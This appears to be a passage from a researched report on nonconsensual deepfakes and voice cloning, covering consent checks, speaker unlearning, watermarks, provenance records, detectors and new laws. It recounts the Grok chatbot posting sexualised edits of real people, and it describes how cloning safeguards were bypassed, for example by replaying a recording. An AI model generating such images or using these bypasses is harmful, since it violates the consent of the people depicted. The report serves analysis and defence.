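In schools, the person who makes the images often knows the person they show. A mother in Pennsylvania told Silverman that a male student at her teenage daughter's school had allegedly used a different AI app to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls at the school. Her daughter learned of the videos in December 2025, when friends approached her at school. Prosecutors charged the boy with harassment, and he was offered a diversion programme, which usually lets a defendant avoid a conviction. A case this small would barely affect a count of millions of images.

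Politicians are often targeted too. About 6 per cent of the images in the first AI Forensics sample showed public figures. About a third of those, or roughly 400 images, showed political figures, though not all were sexualised. The Center's examples include a sexualised picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister. YAC News's *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) reports that 83 congresswomen have been targeted in the United States, but the site is strongly partisan and the figure needs confirmation from a more neutral source.

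Some political deepfakes try to deceive voters about an event, and others try to degrade the person. A politician can answer a forged picture of a secret meeting by proving that she was elsewhere. Such proof helps little against a sexualised picture, which can humiliate her even if nobody believes the scene took place.

### Why a picture known to be fake still harms

Someone could argue that a clearly labelled synthetic nude does little harm, because it exposes no secret (the editing model invented the body) and the label would correct any false belief.

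The Grok images come close to testing this argument. When a user tagged @Grok, the chatbot's own account posted the result in the same thread, so readers could see that software had made it, but people still objected. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". She was complaining about the lack of consent, which a label would not have fixed.

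The argument also assumes that privacy means secrecy. Canadian law protects information about an identifiable person, and the privacy commissioner's office reasons that a deepfake counts as such information because it appears to be about a specific individual, even if what it shows is false. A woman who posts a holiday photograph for friends has chosen its audience and purpose, and a sexualised edit changes both without her consent.

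Labels that mark an image as fake can also get lost. Someone can save a picture and send it on without the thread that explained it, and the images that stayed online at direct addresses had already lost that context. An employer who receives such a copy may not know that it is fake. This also makes blackmail possible, because the victim only has to fear that some recipients will believe the picture or enjoy it. At school, classmates who know that a video is fake have still watched it, and the girl it shows has to see them every day.

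The Canadian office lists reputational, psychological and financial harm, including lost work and sexual blackmail, as real risks. YAC News reports that survivors described fear, lost work and months spent trying to get images removed. This evidence is testimony and a regulator's reasoning, so it shows what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

Some unflattering or revealing edits are not abuse. Musk chose to publish the picture of himself in a bikini, but a classifier could rate a similar picture of a stranger, published without consent, as equally harmless. Software that examines only the image cannot detect whether the person shown agreed to its publication.

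## Checking consent before a voice or face is copied

Shaham and colleagues said that anyone who presents speech from a voice converter like theirs should disclose that software produced it, and that users should first obtain consent from everyone involved, including the source and target speakers. The target speaker's consent matters because listeners will think they are hearing that person. The source speaker's consent matters too, because converters usually keep the source's rhythm and pitch movement. An actor who records a line for conversion supplies a performance as well as the words.

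### Other people with a claim

Cloning systems also learn from recordings of thousands of people who were never asked about cloning. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), which cloned voices from existing speech collections, acknowledges that a licence to use a recording is not consent to generate new sentences in the speaker's voice. The researchers had not obtained that consent, so they restricted the synthetic audio to approved non-commercial research. They removed the speakers' names but did not consider the speakers fully anonymous, since a voice alone can identify a person.

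In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) built a Turkish speech generator for the company PatientDesk AI, training it partly on 1,772 hours of filtered audio from YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The uploader chooses a video's licence, but other people may speak in the video, so the licence doesn't show that every speaker consented. The other 90 per cent of the training audio was synthetic speech in invented voices. This reduces the consent problem but doesn't remove it, because the larger model that generated the speech was presumably trained on recordings of real people.

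The dead cannot consent, so a service has to rely on what they agreed to while alive or on their relatives, who may disagree with each other. When a photograph shows several people, one person's consent does not cover the others. A bride might agree to an edit of her dress in a wedding picture, but the edit may also change the face of the guest beside her, because image editors often make changes that nobody requested, as Nair and colleagues found.

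### Recording, copying and later use

Suppose a narrator agrees to record an audiobook. The publisher then wants to clone her voice to correct a few misread lines, and later to use the clone for a second book or an advertisement. Her agreement to the recording covers none of these uses, and her agreement to the corrections doesn't cover the advertisement. A single checkbox can't record these distinctions. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in the design study *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) raised concerns about how services would save cloned voices, who could access them and how they would be used. They proposed explicit consent, openness about synthetic voices and accountability for misuse.

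Withdrawing consent could mean that a service stops generating new speech, deletes the cloned voice or deletes the original recordings. Saygili and colleagues store each of their "professional clones", the ones that match the speaker most closely, as a small add-on to the main model, so deleting one leaves the other voices intact. They delete the uploaded recordings seven days after training. No service can recall audio files that users have already downloaded and passed on.

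Removing someone's recordings from the training data does little to stop a model copying their voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, retrained a cloning model from scratch without the recordings of ten people. The average similarity between those people's real and cloned voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model could still copy a voice from a short sample, even if that voice was not in its training data.

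### The ticked box

In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning companies. Its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings, sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. The table combines accounts from IT Brew (2025) and NBC Miami.

| Company | Step required before cloning | Price of a clone |
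|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or make a similar statement | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick a box or make a similar statement | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick a box or make a similar statement | Free |
| Lovo | Tick a box or make a similar statement | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | $1 |
| Descript | Read out and record a consent statement | Free |

Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to bypass, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective and hard to defeat except with a clone from another service. Both accounts can be true, since four of the other services would have made that clone for anyone who ticked a box. Consumer Reports concluded in its own summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that these four fail to take basic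 steps against unauthorised cloning. It asked all companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent.

The test shows that a user could clone someone without asking, but it doesn't measure how often users do so. Consumer Reports chose the companies to represent different approaches, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market.

A ticked box shows only that a user claimed to have permission. The claim may help a company justify closing an account, or help a victim prove that the user lied. It provides no evidence of consent from the speaker, who may not know the service exists.

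Speechify faced another challenge in July 2026. Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) summarises a complaint the advocacy group prepared with law students at UCLA. The complaint alleges that one person can clone dozens of voices on Speechify without the company intervening. The summary also cites $445 million in losses to impersonation scams among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, but that figure does not show how much Speechify's clones contributed.

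ElevenLabs' *Safety* page now describes several layers of protection, including vetting customers when they sign up, monitoring with software and human reviewers, and banning serious or persistent offenders. It mentions "technological verification" only for the company's Professional Voice Cloning tool. The company also acknowledges that safeguards sometimes block honest users and miss malicious ones.

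### Reading a sentence aloud

A stronger check requires the speaker to be present. Saygili and colleagues describe theirs in detail:

1. The user uploads one to five minutes of the voice.
2. The service displays a random Turkish sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, which expires after 15 minutes.
3. The speaker reads it aloud in the browser.
4. A speech recogniser checks that the recording contains the right sentence.
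5. The service compares the speaker embedding of the reading with the uploaded recordings and requires a similarity of at least 0.45.

The random sentence blocks the trick that Consumer Reports used on Resemble AI, because an old recording is very unlikely to contain that sentence. The comparison stops a user from passing the check by reading the sentence in their own voice. In one live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, and the service rejected it within three seconds.

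Saygili and colleagues set the threshold using 13 consenting speakers. They report that it wrongly accepts 0.45 per cent of pairs from different people, or about 11 of the 2,460 pairs they tested. Their reported rate of wrongly rejecting genuine readings, 0.5 per cent, is less certain. They had only 84 pairs from the same speaker, so a single rejection would be 1.2 per cent, and the 0.5 per cent figure can't come from simply counting rejected pairs. Even if none of the 84 pairs were rejected, the true rate could still be about 3.5 per cent.

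The different-speaker pairs also don't represent a fraudster, who could present a clone instead of another person's voice. A bank's voice check carries the same risk. In Saygili and colleagues' tests, clones made from five seconds of speech had an average similarity of 0.56 to the real speaker, and those made from 20 to 30 seconds scored 0.64 to 0.67. If the check uses the same speaker network as those tests, the average clone would pass easily.

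The service guards against this attack by refusing to synthesise any sentence that a check is currently waiting for. But another company's service, or a downloaded model, could produce the sentence well within 15 minutes. Stopping this would require a detector that recognises synthetic speech, or cooperation between all cloning services.

The check also applies only to professional clones. For an instant clone, made from 3 to 30 seconds of audio, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed. In one comparison, instant clones were less similar to the speaker than professional clones, scoring 0.651 against 0.770. Even so, anyone willing to lie can make a copy that may be good enough for a phone scam. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add live verification for instant clones.

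ElevenLabs uses a similar reading test for professional clones, and a voice's real owner can fail it. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* recommends using a microphone that sounds like the uploaded audio, speaking in a similar style and reading each line only once. A customer who uses up every attempt can wait 24 hours or contact support. The advice suggests that the microphone and speaking style affect the comparison as well as the voice, as they generally do with speaker embeddings. ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* specifies that the service receives the reading as an audio file. The words and voice in the file do not establish whether a person or a loudspeaker produced the sound.

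Requiring a live reading as proof of consent excludes people who can no longer speak, who have some of the best reasons to want a voice clone. Sarah Ezekiel, whose voice was rebuilt by engineers from an old home video, could not have passed this check. These users need another option, such as having a person check their identity and their ownership of the recording.

Even a perfect match between voices cannot show that the speaker agreed freely. An employer or an abusive partner could pressure someone into reading the sentence. A caller posing as a bank employee could ask the target to read it "for security", although phone audio might lower the similarity score. A random sentence makes this deception easier because it need not mention cloning, whereas Descript's consent statement tells the speaker what it is for. A service could combine the two by adding random words to a statement that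 names the company and the intended use. Speakers would then know more about what they were agreeing to, but they could still be pressured.

### Protected voices and controlled likenesses

Some services block clones of particular people. According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, the company detects and prevents clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures. This check does not depend on the user's honesty, but it only detects when an uploaded voice resembles one on the list. It does not protect a private person whose voice a scammer wants to use to deceive their parents. ElevenLabs says it is evaluating more voices and working to extend the safeguard to other languages.

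Before the 2024 elections, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to clone the voices of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, with six popular tools. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that the center concluded the tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections". The test is too old to show how well today's lists work.

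OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, had a feature called cameos that gave people control over the use of their likeness. Users recorded a short video of themselves, chose who could put them in generated scenes, and could later revoke that permission or remove a video. This comes closer to consent for each use than a single check before copying does. But a user who lets a friend use their likeness has not approved every scene the friend might invent, and removing a video from the app does not remove copies saved elsewhere.

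Photo-editing services have no simple equivalent of the reading test. A service could compare an uploaded portrait with a live selfie, which would work for people editing pictures of themselves. But that check would stop a parent from brightening a picture of a toddler, or a grandson from restoring an old family portrait. Providers can instead restrict what an edit may show, whether or not the person pictured has agreed. In January 2026, for example, X announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing.

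### Making a model unable to copy someone

All these checks are separate from the model. Saygili and colleagues keep their model's weights private, but someone who downloads a model such as F5-TTS can run it without the checks. Researchers have therefore tried to change models so that they cannot copy a particular person's voice, an approach called *speaker unlearning*.

Kim and colleagues started with a model that fills in missing speech and speaks in a random voice when it receives text without a voice sample. They trained a copy of it to speak in a random voice whenever it received a sample of someone it was supposed to forget, while also training it on its normal task with everyone else's voices. They chose random voices because a fixed change to the voice, such as a lower pitch, would be easy to reverse.

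After they did this for ten people, the similarity between those people and their clones fell from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level for two different people. For other speakers it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the word error rate rose from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. Listeners agreed that the clones no longer resembled the ten people. The method also worked for someone not in the original training data, cutting similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

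The method did much worse on a different model, F5-TTS. When *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied it there, similarity for the people to be forgotten fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and similarity for everyone else also fell, from 0.678 to 0.549. Training took 430 hours (about 18 days) on two graphics processors, and each new opt-out request would require more training.

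TruS requires no training. It averages the model's internal activity for 30 other speakers and finds the direction in which the person who has opted out differs from that average. As the model generates speech, TruS subtracts 1.2 times the activity along that direction, so a value of 5 becomes −1. Shen and colleagues used a similar subtraction to add glasses to a face without changing its age. TruS cut speaker similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it. For people outside the training data, the word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. These similarities are still well above the 0.169 that Kim and colleagues achieved on their model, so a listener might still recognise the person.

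TruS acts only on the voices of people who have opted out, so other voices are unaffected. To recognise the people who have opted out, the service has to keep a speaker embedding of each of them. Anyone with the model's weights can run the model without TruS.

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested how many people's voices a model can be trained not to clone. They trained a small part of StyleTTS2, an open speech generator, to produce someone else's voice when given a blocked person's sample. Their strongest version added a penalty that pushed the output away from the blocked voices. The separation score in the table is the probability that a clone of an unblocked person is closer to that person's sample than a clone of a blocked person is to theirs. A score of 0.5 means that blocking had no effect.

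| People blocked | Similarity, blocked people | Similarity, everyone else | Separation score | Word error rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 2.9% |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 3.7% |

Without blocking, clones scored about 0.88 for both groups. Replacing a sample with a different person's voice gave a score of about 0.63, so these scores can't be compared directly with those of the other two studies. Blocking one person worked well, although speech produced from their samples became less natural and had a word error rate of 7.9 per cent. With 100 people blocked, their voices were cloned almost as well as the others, and everyone else's clones got worse.

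Another test used a filter outside the model, which compared each sample with the blocked person's recordings and substituted another voice when the similarity exceeded 0.86. Even with only one person blocked, similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter must have replaced nearly every voice. A filter that was told who each speaker was did not cause this drop. The threshold was a default that a service could improve, but the result shows that a list of protected voices with a badly tuned threshold could block many unrelated people.

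Kim and colleagues raise a related objection that better tuning would not settle. Protecting one person's voice may prevent people who sound similar from using the technology, even to copy their own voices. As the list of protected voices grows, more people will sound like someone on it.

None of these methods offers much protection against someone who controls the model. Saygili and colleagues fit their own model closely to a new voice with about two minutes of training and little more than a minute of speech. Similar training might restore a voice that another model had unlearned, but Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave tests of deliberate recovery to later work. A user could also keep a copy of the model from before the change, or switch to one whose developers never received the person's request.

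## Marking and detecting synthetic voices and images

Once a model can copy someone's voice or appearance, the remaining tools act on the recordings and pictures. A company can mark what its generator produces, a camera or editing program can attach a signed history to a file, and whoever receives a file can run a detector on it. People can also alter their own photographs or recordings before publishing them.

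### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a faint signal that software adds to a recording or picture and that a matching program can find later. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a watermark for speech. It consists of two networks that train together:

1. A generator receives a recording, s, and outputs a very quiet waveform of the same length, δ. The marked recording is the sum, s + δ.
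2. The training program replaces random tenths of a second with the unmarked original, silence or another recording.
3. It then applies an edit, such as a filter, noise, an echo or a change of speed.
4. A detector estimates, for each of the 16,000 samples in a second, the probability that the mark is present.

The detector learns to find the mark despite the edits, while the generator learns to make the mark easier to detect but still inaudible. The detector estimates whether each sample is marked and flags a clip if the average estimate exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. The sample-level estimates also let it locate a short insertion. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the detector located that second almost exactly.

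AudioSeal hides the mark under the speech, because a louder sound keeps people from hearing a quieter one at a similar pitch. During training, the program compares the loudness of the mark and the speech in short windows of each frequency band, and gives the most weight to the windows where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. If the mark is 30 decibels quieter than the speech in one window and 10 decibels quieter in another, almost all the weight falls on the 10-decibel window. Listeners rated marked recordings 77 out of 100 on average and unmarked ones 80.

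Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested AudioSeal on 1,000 recordings, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked ones.

| Change to the marked recording | Marks found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| MP3, Vorbis or Opus compression | 100% |
| Background noise | 99.9% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% |
| Four newer neural codecs | 0.9% to 2.2% |

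The detector found about 1 per cent of the marks after the four neural codecs, about as many as it would by flagging recordings at random, so the codecs practically erased them. These codecs rebuild the sound from a short code, which need not preserve a signal that people can't hear. A service that stored or transmitted speech this way could therefore remove marks unintentionally. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) found the same pattern. AudioSeal's detector detected every mark after MP3 or AAC compression, between 55 and 91 per cent after one neural codec at three quality settings, and none after another.

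Juvela also trained a new watermark against two of the newer codecs. Its detector found 63 to 98 per cent of the marks after neural coding, depending on the codec tested, but only 25 per cent after reverberation.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google puts on all the images its AI produces. One network adds the mark to a finished image, so the method works with any image generator. Another network reads the mark, which can also carry a short message, for example to distinguish one generator from another.

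Google tested a version of SynthID that it offers to partner companies. It applied 30 common changes, including crops, colour shifts, noise and compression, to 10,000 photographs and set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the marks when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every change was at its most severe. The best of the seven competing methods found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent in the same two tests. These are Google's own figures, and they cover everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

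OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to its images from May 2026 and to supported audio from July. In October, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can check a file. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). That list omits the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which InfoQ (2026) had named as a SynthID adopter in May. If the site finds no mark, a person may have made the file, another company's model may have made it, or heavy editing may have destroyed the mark.

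The website has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Restricting access can also improve security. San Roman and colleagues found that a watermark is easier to remove the more an attacker knows about its detector, and they recommend keeping the detector's weights secret. Public checking then depends on the company that runs the detector.

An invisible mark also doesn't help a viewer who never checks for it. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible mark from its AI images, while the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

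### Signed provenance records

A *provenance record* describes a file's origin and edits. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI service writes statements about the file, such as "created with generative AI", and adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can then check who signed the statements and whether the file has changed since.

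*Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, explains that the signed record establishes that a particular signer made particular claims about the file, but not whether the content is true. For example, if someone photographs a screen that shows a deepfake, the camera can accurately sign the result as a photograph.

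A missing provenance record does not show whether a file is authentic or synthetic. Signing is generally voluntary, and a photographer may withhold details to protect their privacy or a source. Records are also easily lost. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and format changes among the causes.

Social networks lose many provenance records. The AI Incident Database reprints a test in which The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. None of them kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication of the video's origin.

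Indicator later posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, to five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These posts should have been easy to label, because Indicator used well-known tools and did not try to hide the material's origin.

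Part of the problem is that the companies don't all use the same kind of record. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Google and OpenAI put their declaration in a C2PA record, while Meta uses ordinary photo metadata. Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata, LinkedIn only C2PA, and Pinterest both.

What the NSA calls Durable Content Credentials add a watermark to the file along with the record, and the service stores a fingerprint of the content that it can match against later copies. If a screenshot strips the record, either the watermark or the fingerprint can be used to find it. Watermarks complement records because they survive more changes, though they hold much less information.

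Signed records can also protect genuine recordings. If a politician signs every official video, an unsigned one deserves more suspicion. A signature makes it harder to dismiss an embarrassing but genuine recording as fake. This protection depends on viewers noticing when a signature is missing, which they can't do on a platform that removes all signatures.

### How detectors learn, and what they learn by mistake

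A detector looks for traces that synthesis leaves in a file, so it needs no help from whoever made the file. Engineers train a network on labelled examples to tell genuine files from synthetic ones. For voices, two well-known detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, work from the raw waveform. Newer systems often start from self-supervised networks such as WavLM. Sun and colleagues also describe detectors based on how people produce speech. One reconstructs the vocal tract that would have made a recording and checks whether it is plausible for a human speaker. It detected more than 90 per cent of fakes, even in short clips.

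The labels mark which recordings are synthetic, but not what makes them so. Suppose most of the genuine training recordings are of Ana and most of the synthetic ones are of Ben. The network can get a good score by recognising Ben's voice, and it may then accept a clone of Ana's voice as genuine. If the genuine clips are interviews and the synthetic ones are news scripts, it can learn to tell them apart by content instead.

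San Roman and colleagues found a flaw in a detector for Voicebox, a speech generator from Meta. The detector separated original recordings from Voicebox's output perfectly. The researchers then converted genuine speech to a spectrogram and used a neural network to turn it back into sound. When these recordings replaced the originals, accuracy fell to between 70 and 91 per cent, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 to 19 per cent of them. It had apparently learned to recognise the conversion back into sound, which is only the last step of synthesis.

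Even a file's technical format can mislead a detector. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an entry in a 2026 detection contest that included a rule based on the sample rate, the number of measurements per second. The system got a perfect score on the deepfakes that other participants made, but wrongly flagged 11.25 per cent of genuine recordings from an unfamiliar source. These errors may be related to the 12.5 per cent of test files with an unusual sample rate, according to the paper. In their own tests, the researchers left out the rule and used only speakers absent from the training data, so the detector could not succeed by remembering a voice.

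### Detectors that separate traces from content

Disentanglement offers a more direct way to avoid these shortcuts. One encoder computes a code for the voice and words, and another computes a code for the traces of synthesis. A decoder rebuilds the recording from the two codes, so together they must hold everything in it. The classifier that labels recordings genuine or synthetic receives only the trace code. A discriminator keeps information about the speaker out of that code, as in Shaham and colleagues' voice converter.

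As a further check, the decoder can combine the traces from a synthetic clip with the voice and words from a genuine one, and the detector should classify the result as synthetic. UCF, a 2023 detector for altered faces, also separates traces specific to one forgery method from those that several methods share. It bases its decision on the shared traces, which an unfamiliar method is more likely to leave.

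Like other attempts to separate factors, this design needs the factors to vary independently in the training data. If every recording of Ana is genuine and every recording of Ben is synthetic, a trace code that hides the speaker also hides whether the recording is synthetic. Engineers can avoid this by including genuine and synthetic recordings of each person. Even then, the trace code may retain information about the speaker that the discriminator fails to detect, and a new generator may leave traces absent from the encoder's training data.

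### Benchmarks and recordings from real use

The main benchmarks for voice detectors come from ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015. The best detectors make almost no errors on the older benchmarks. Another measure of a detector is its *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

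| Test material | Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | BreathNet | 0.23% |
| ASVspoof 2021, average of two tests | BreathNet | 1.51% |
| ASVspoof 5 | Ensemble of five networks | 17.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | AASIST | 29.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | RawNet2 | 36.0% |

The first two rows come from *BreathNet* (2026), which uses breathing sounds as a cue, and the others from *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis* (2026). ASVspoof 5 is harder because it includes crowdsourced fakes and attacks designed to fool detectors. The best entries in that contest did better than the ensemble's 17.7 per cent.

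The ensemble's AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.718 on In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity deepfakes. It might do worse still on completely unfamiliar material, because the researchers had tuned it on a separate part of the same collection. *BreathNet*, by contrast, reports its largest gain over earlier detectors on In-the-Wild.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 collects deepfakes that people encountered in 2024 on social media and on services that check suspicious files. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the AUC of leading audio detectors was about 50 per cent lower on this collection than on earlier benchmarks. Since an AUC can't exceed 1 and guessing gives 0.5, the detectors did about as well as guessing. None of the existing benchmarks the paper reviews contain speech from the newest generators. Scam calls are likely to be emotional and unscripted,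 but the paper reports that most detection research uses neutral, read speech.

All six detectors that *DetectZoo* (2026) tested on a sample of ASVspoof 2019 had an AUC above 0.978, but training methods that worked very well on such benchmarks did not necessarily work on realistic recordings. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) found that specialised detectors often excel on one benchmark and fail on others. A low error rate is therefore good evidence of how a detector performs on recordings similar to the test set, but weak evidence of how it performs on anything else.

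### One fake in a thousand calls

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, and 100 of them use a cloned voice. A detector that misses 5 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine calls would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
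| Genuine calls | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged calls, about 2 per cent, are fake. At the ensemble's 17.7 per cent error rate on ASVspoof 5, that share would be about 0.5 per cent. Even at the 0.23 per cent error rate that BreathNet achieved on the easiest benchmark, it would be only about 30 per cent.

In the table, a flag still raises the chance that a call is fake from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent. That doesn't justify refusing the customer, but it may justify a small extra step, such as calling back on a known number. A flagged call is more likely to be fake where fakes are more common. If one call in ten were fake, 68 per cent of flagged calls would be fake.

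The bank could also set a stricter threshold, which gives fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that processes a billion clips a day. A detector that caught half of the synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones would send about a million genuine clips to human reviewers every day. The same calculation applies to watermark detectors, although their false alarm rates can be much lower.

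### Altering a recording or photograph before publishing it

People can also try to make their own recordings and photographs harder to copy by adding a *protective perturbation*, a small change that a person barely notices but that makes a neural network misidentify the voice or face. Unlike speaker unlearning, which changes the model, this method changes the material that someone might feed into it.

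If x is the original and E computes its embedding, the software searches for a small change δ that makes E(x + δ) as different as possible from E(x). Some versions push the embedding towards a different person's. In the earlier example, Ana's clip had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.96 to her own centroid and 0.8 to Ben's. If the change moved the embedding to (1, 0), the cosines would be 0.6 and 1. A generator that takes the voice from this embedding would then produce a voice closer to Ben's, even though the recording still sounds like Ana.

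The best-known tools did well in their developers' tests. Fawkes, a 2020 tool from the University of Chicago, prevented face recognition more than 95 per cent of the time, but only a little over 80 per cent when the recogniser also had some unaltered photographs of the person. AntiFake, a 2023 tool for voices, protected more than 95 per cent of recordings against five speech generators.

Later work has weakened both kinds of protection, partly because the person protecting a photograph has to choose the perturbation once, before publishing it, while whoever copies it can use any model released afterwards. Protection also does nothing for photographs and videos already online, and a few seconds of unaltered speech may be enough to clone a voice. A perturbation may still discourage a casual user with a standard tool, but people would be unwise to publish more because of it.

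### When the maker does not cooperate

The tools differ in who has to act, and this determines how much they help against someone who wants to deceive.

| Tool | Who has to act | Use if the maker does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on synthetic files | The company that runs the generator | Only if the maker uses a participating service and the mark survives |
| Signed record on synthetic files | The generator, and every platform that passes the file on | Very little, since records are easy to lose or remove |
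| Signed record on genuine files | The real speaker or photographer | Useful if audiences know to expect a signature |
| Detector | Whoever receives the file | Works without cooperation, but unreliable on unfamiliar generators |
| Protective perturbation | The person at risk, before publishing | Some protection against the models it was designed for |

A company can watermark what its model produces even if the user doesn't want it to. Most people who make abusive pictures with a commercial chatbot don't control the chatbot, so its operator could mark every image and trace a reported one to an account. Watermarking doesn't help against a fraudster who runs a downloaded voice model that adds no watermark, and laws that require companies to mark their output have the same limit.

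People who receive files from such models can rely only on detection and on checks that do not depend on the file. Human listeners are a poor substitute for a detector, since they also struggle to recognise clones. People can check a suspected phone scam by calling back, but there is no equivalent check for a sexualised picture. A detector could help the woman in the picture convince others that it is fake, but it can't undo the copying or stop the picture from spreading.

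## What the law requires

A company doesn't have to mark its output or remove an abusive picture unless a law requires it. Many countries now have such laws, but they cover different acts. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it on his own computer commits a crime in England, but not under the main US statute, which punishes publication.

### Making a copy

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without consent and without reasonably believing that the person consented. The government brought the offence into force in February 2026. Requesting such an image is also an offence. Pictures of someone in underwear can count as intimate. Prosecutors need not prove a motive or that anyone else saw the picture. A court can impose a short prison sentence, a fine or both.

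In South Korea, making or distributing a sexual deepfake has carried up to seven years in prison since October 2024, whether or not the maker meant to share it. Buying, keeping or watching one carries up to three years.

Other laws target the tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including simulations of the voice. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation, though a general cloning service could argue that its main purpose is lawful. Victims can sue, and a violation is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of just under a year.

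Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. In an opinion article on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) condemns such apps but argues that the law covers far too much. The courts will have to decide whether the law is constitutional.

European Union negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, from December 2026 the amendments will ban tools that make nonconsensual intimate images. That website is a weak source, and the official text would confirm what the ban covers.

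### Publishing it

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image online. This part of the law took effect on 19 May 2025, and it covers both real images and "digital forgeries". A forgery must show an identifiable person and look authentic to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

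- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image does not show a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or the image caused psychological, financial or reputational harm.

When the victim is a child, prosecutors must instead prove intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Separate laws, with heavier penalties, cover child sexual abuse material. The table gives the maximum prison terms under the new law.

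| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or forged image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forged image | 18 months | 30 months |

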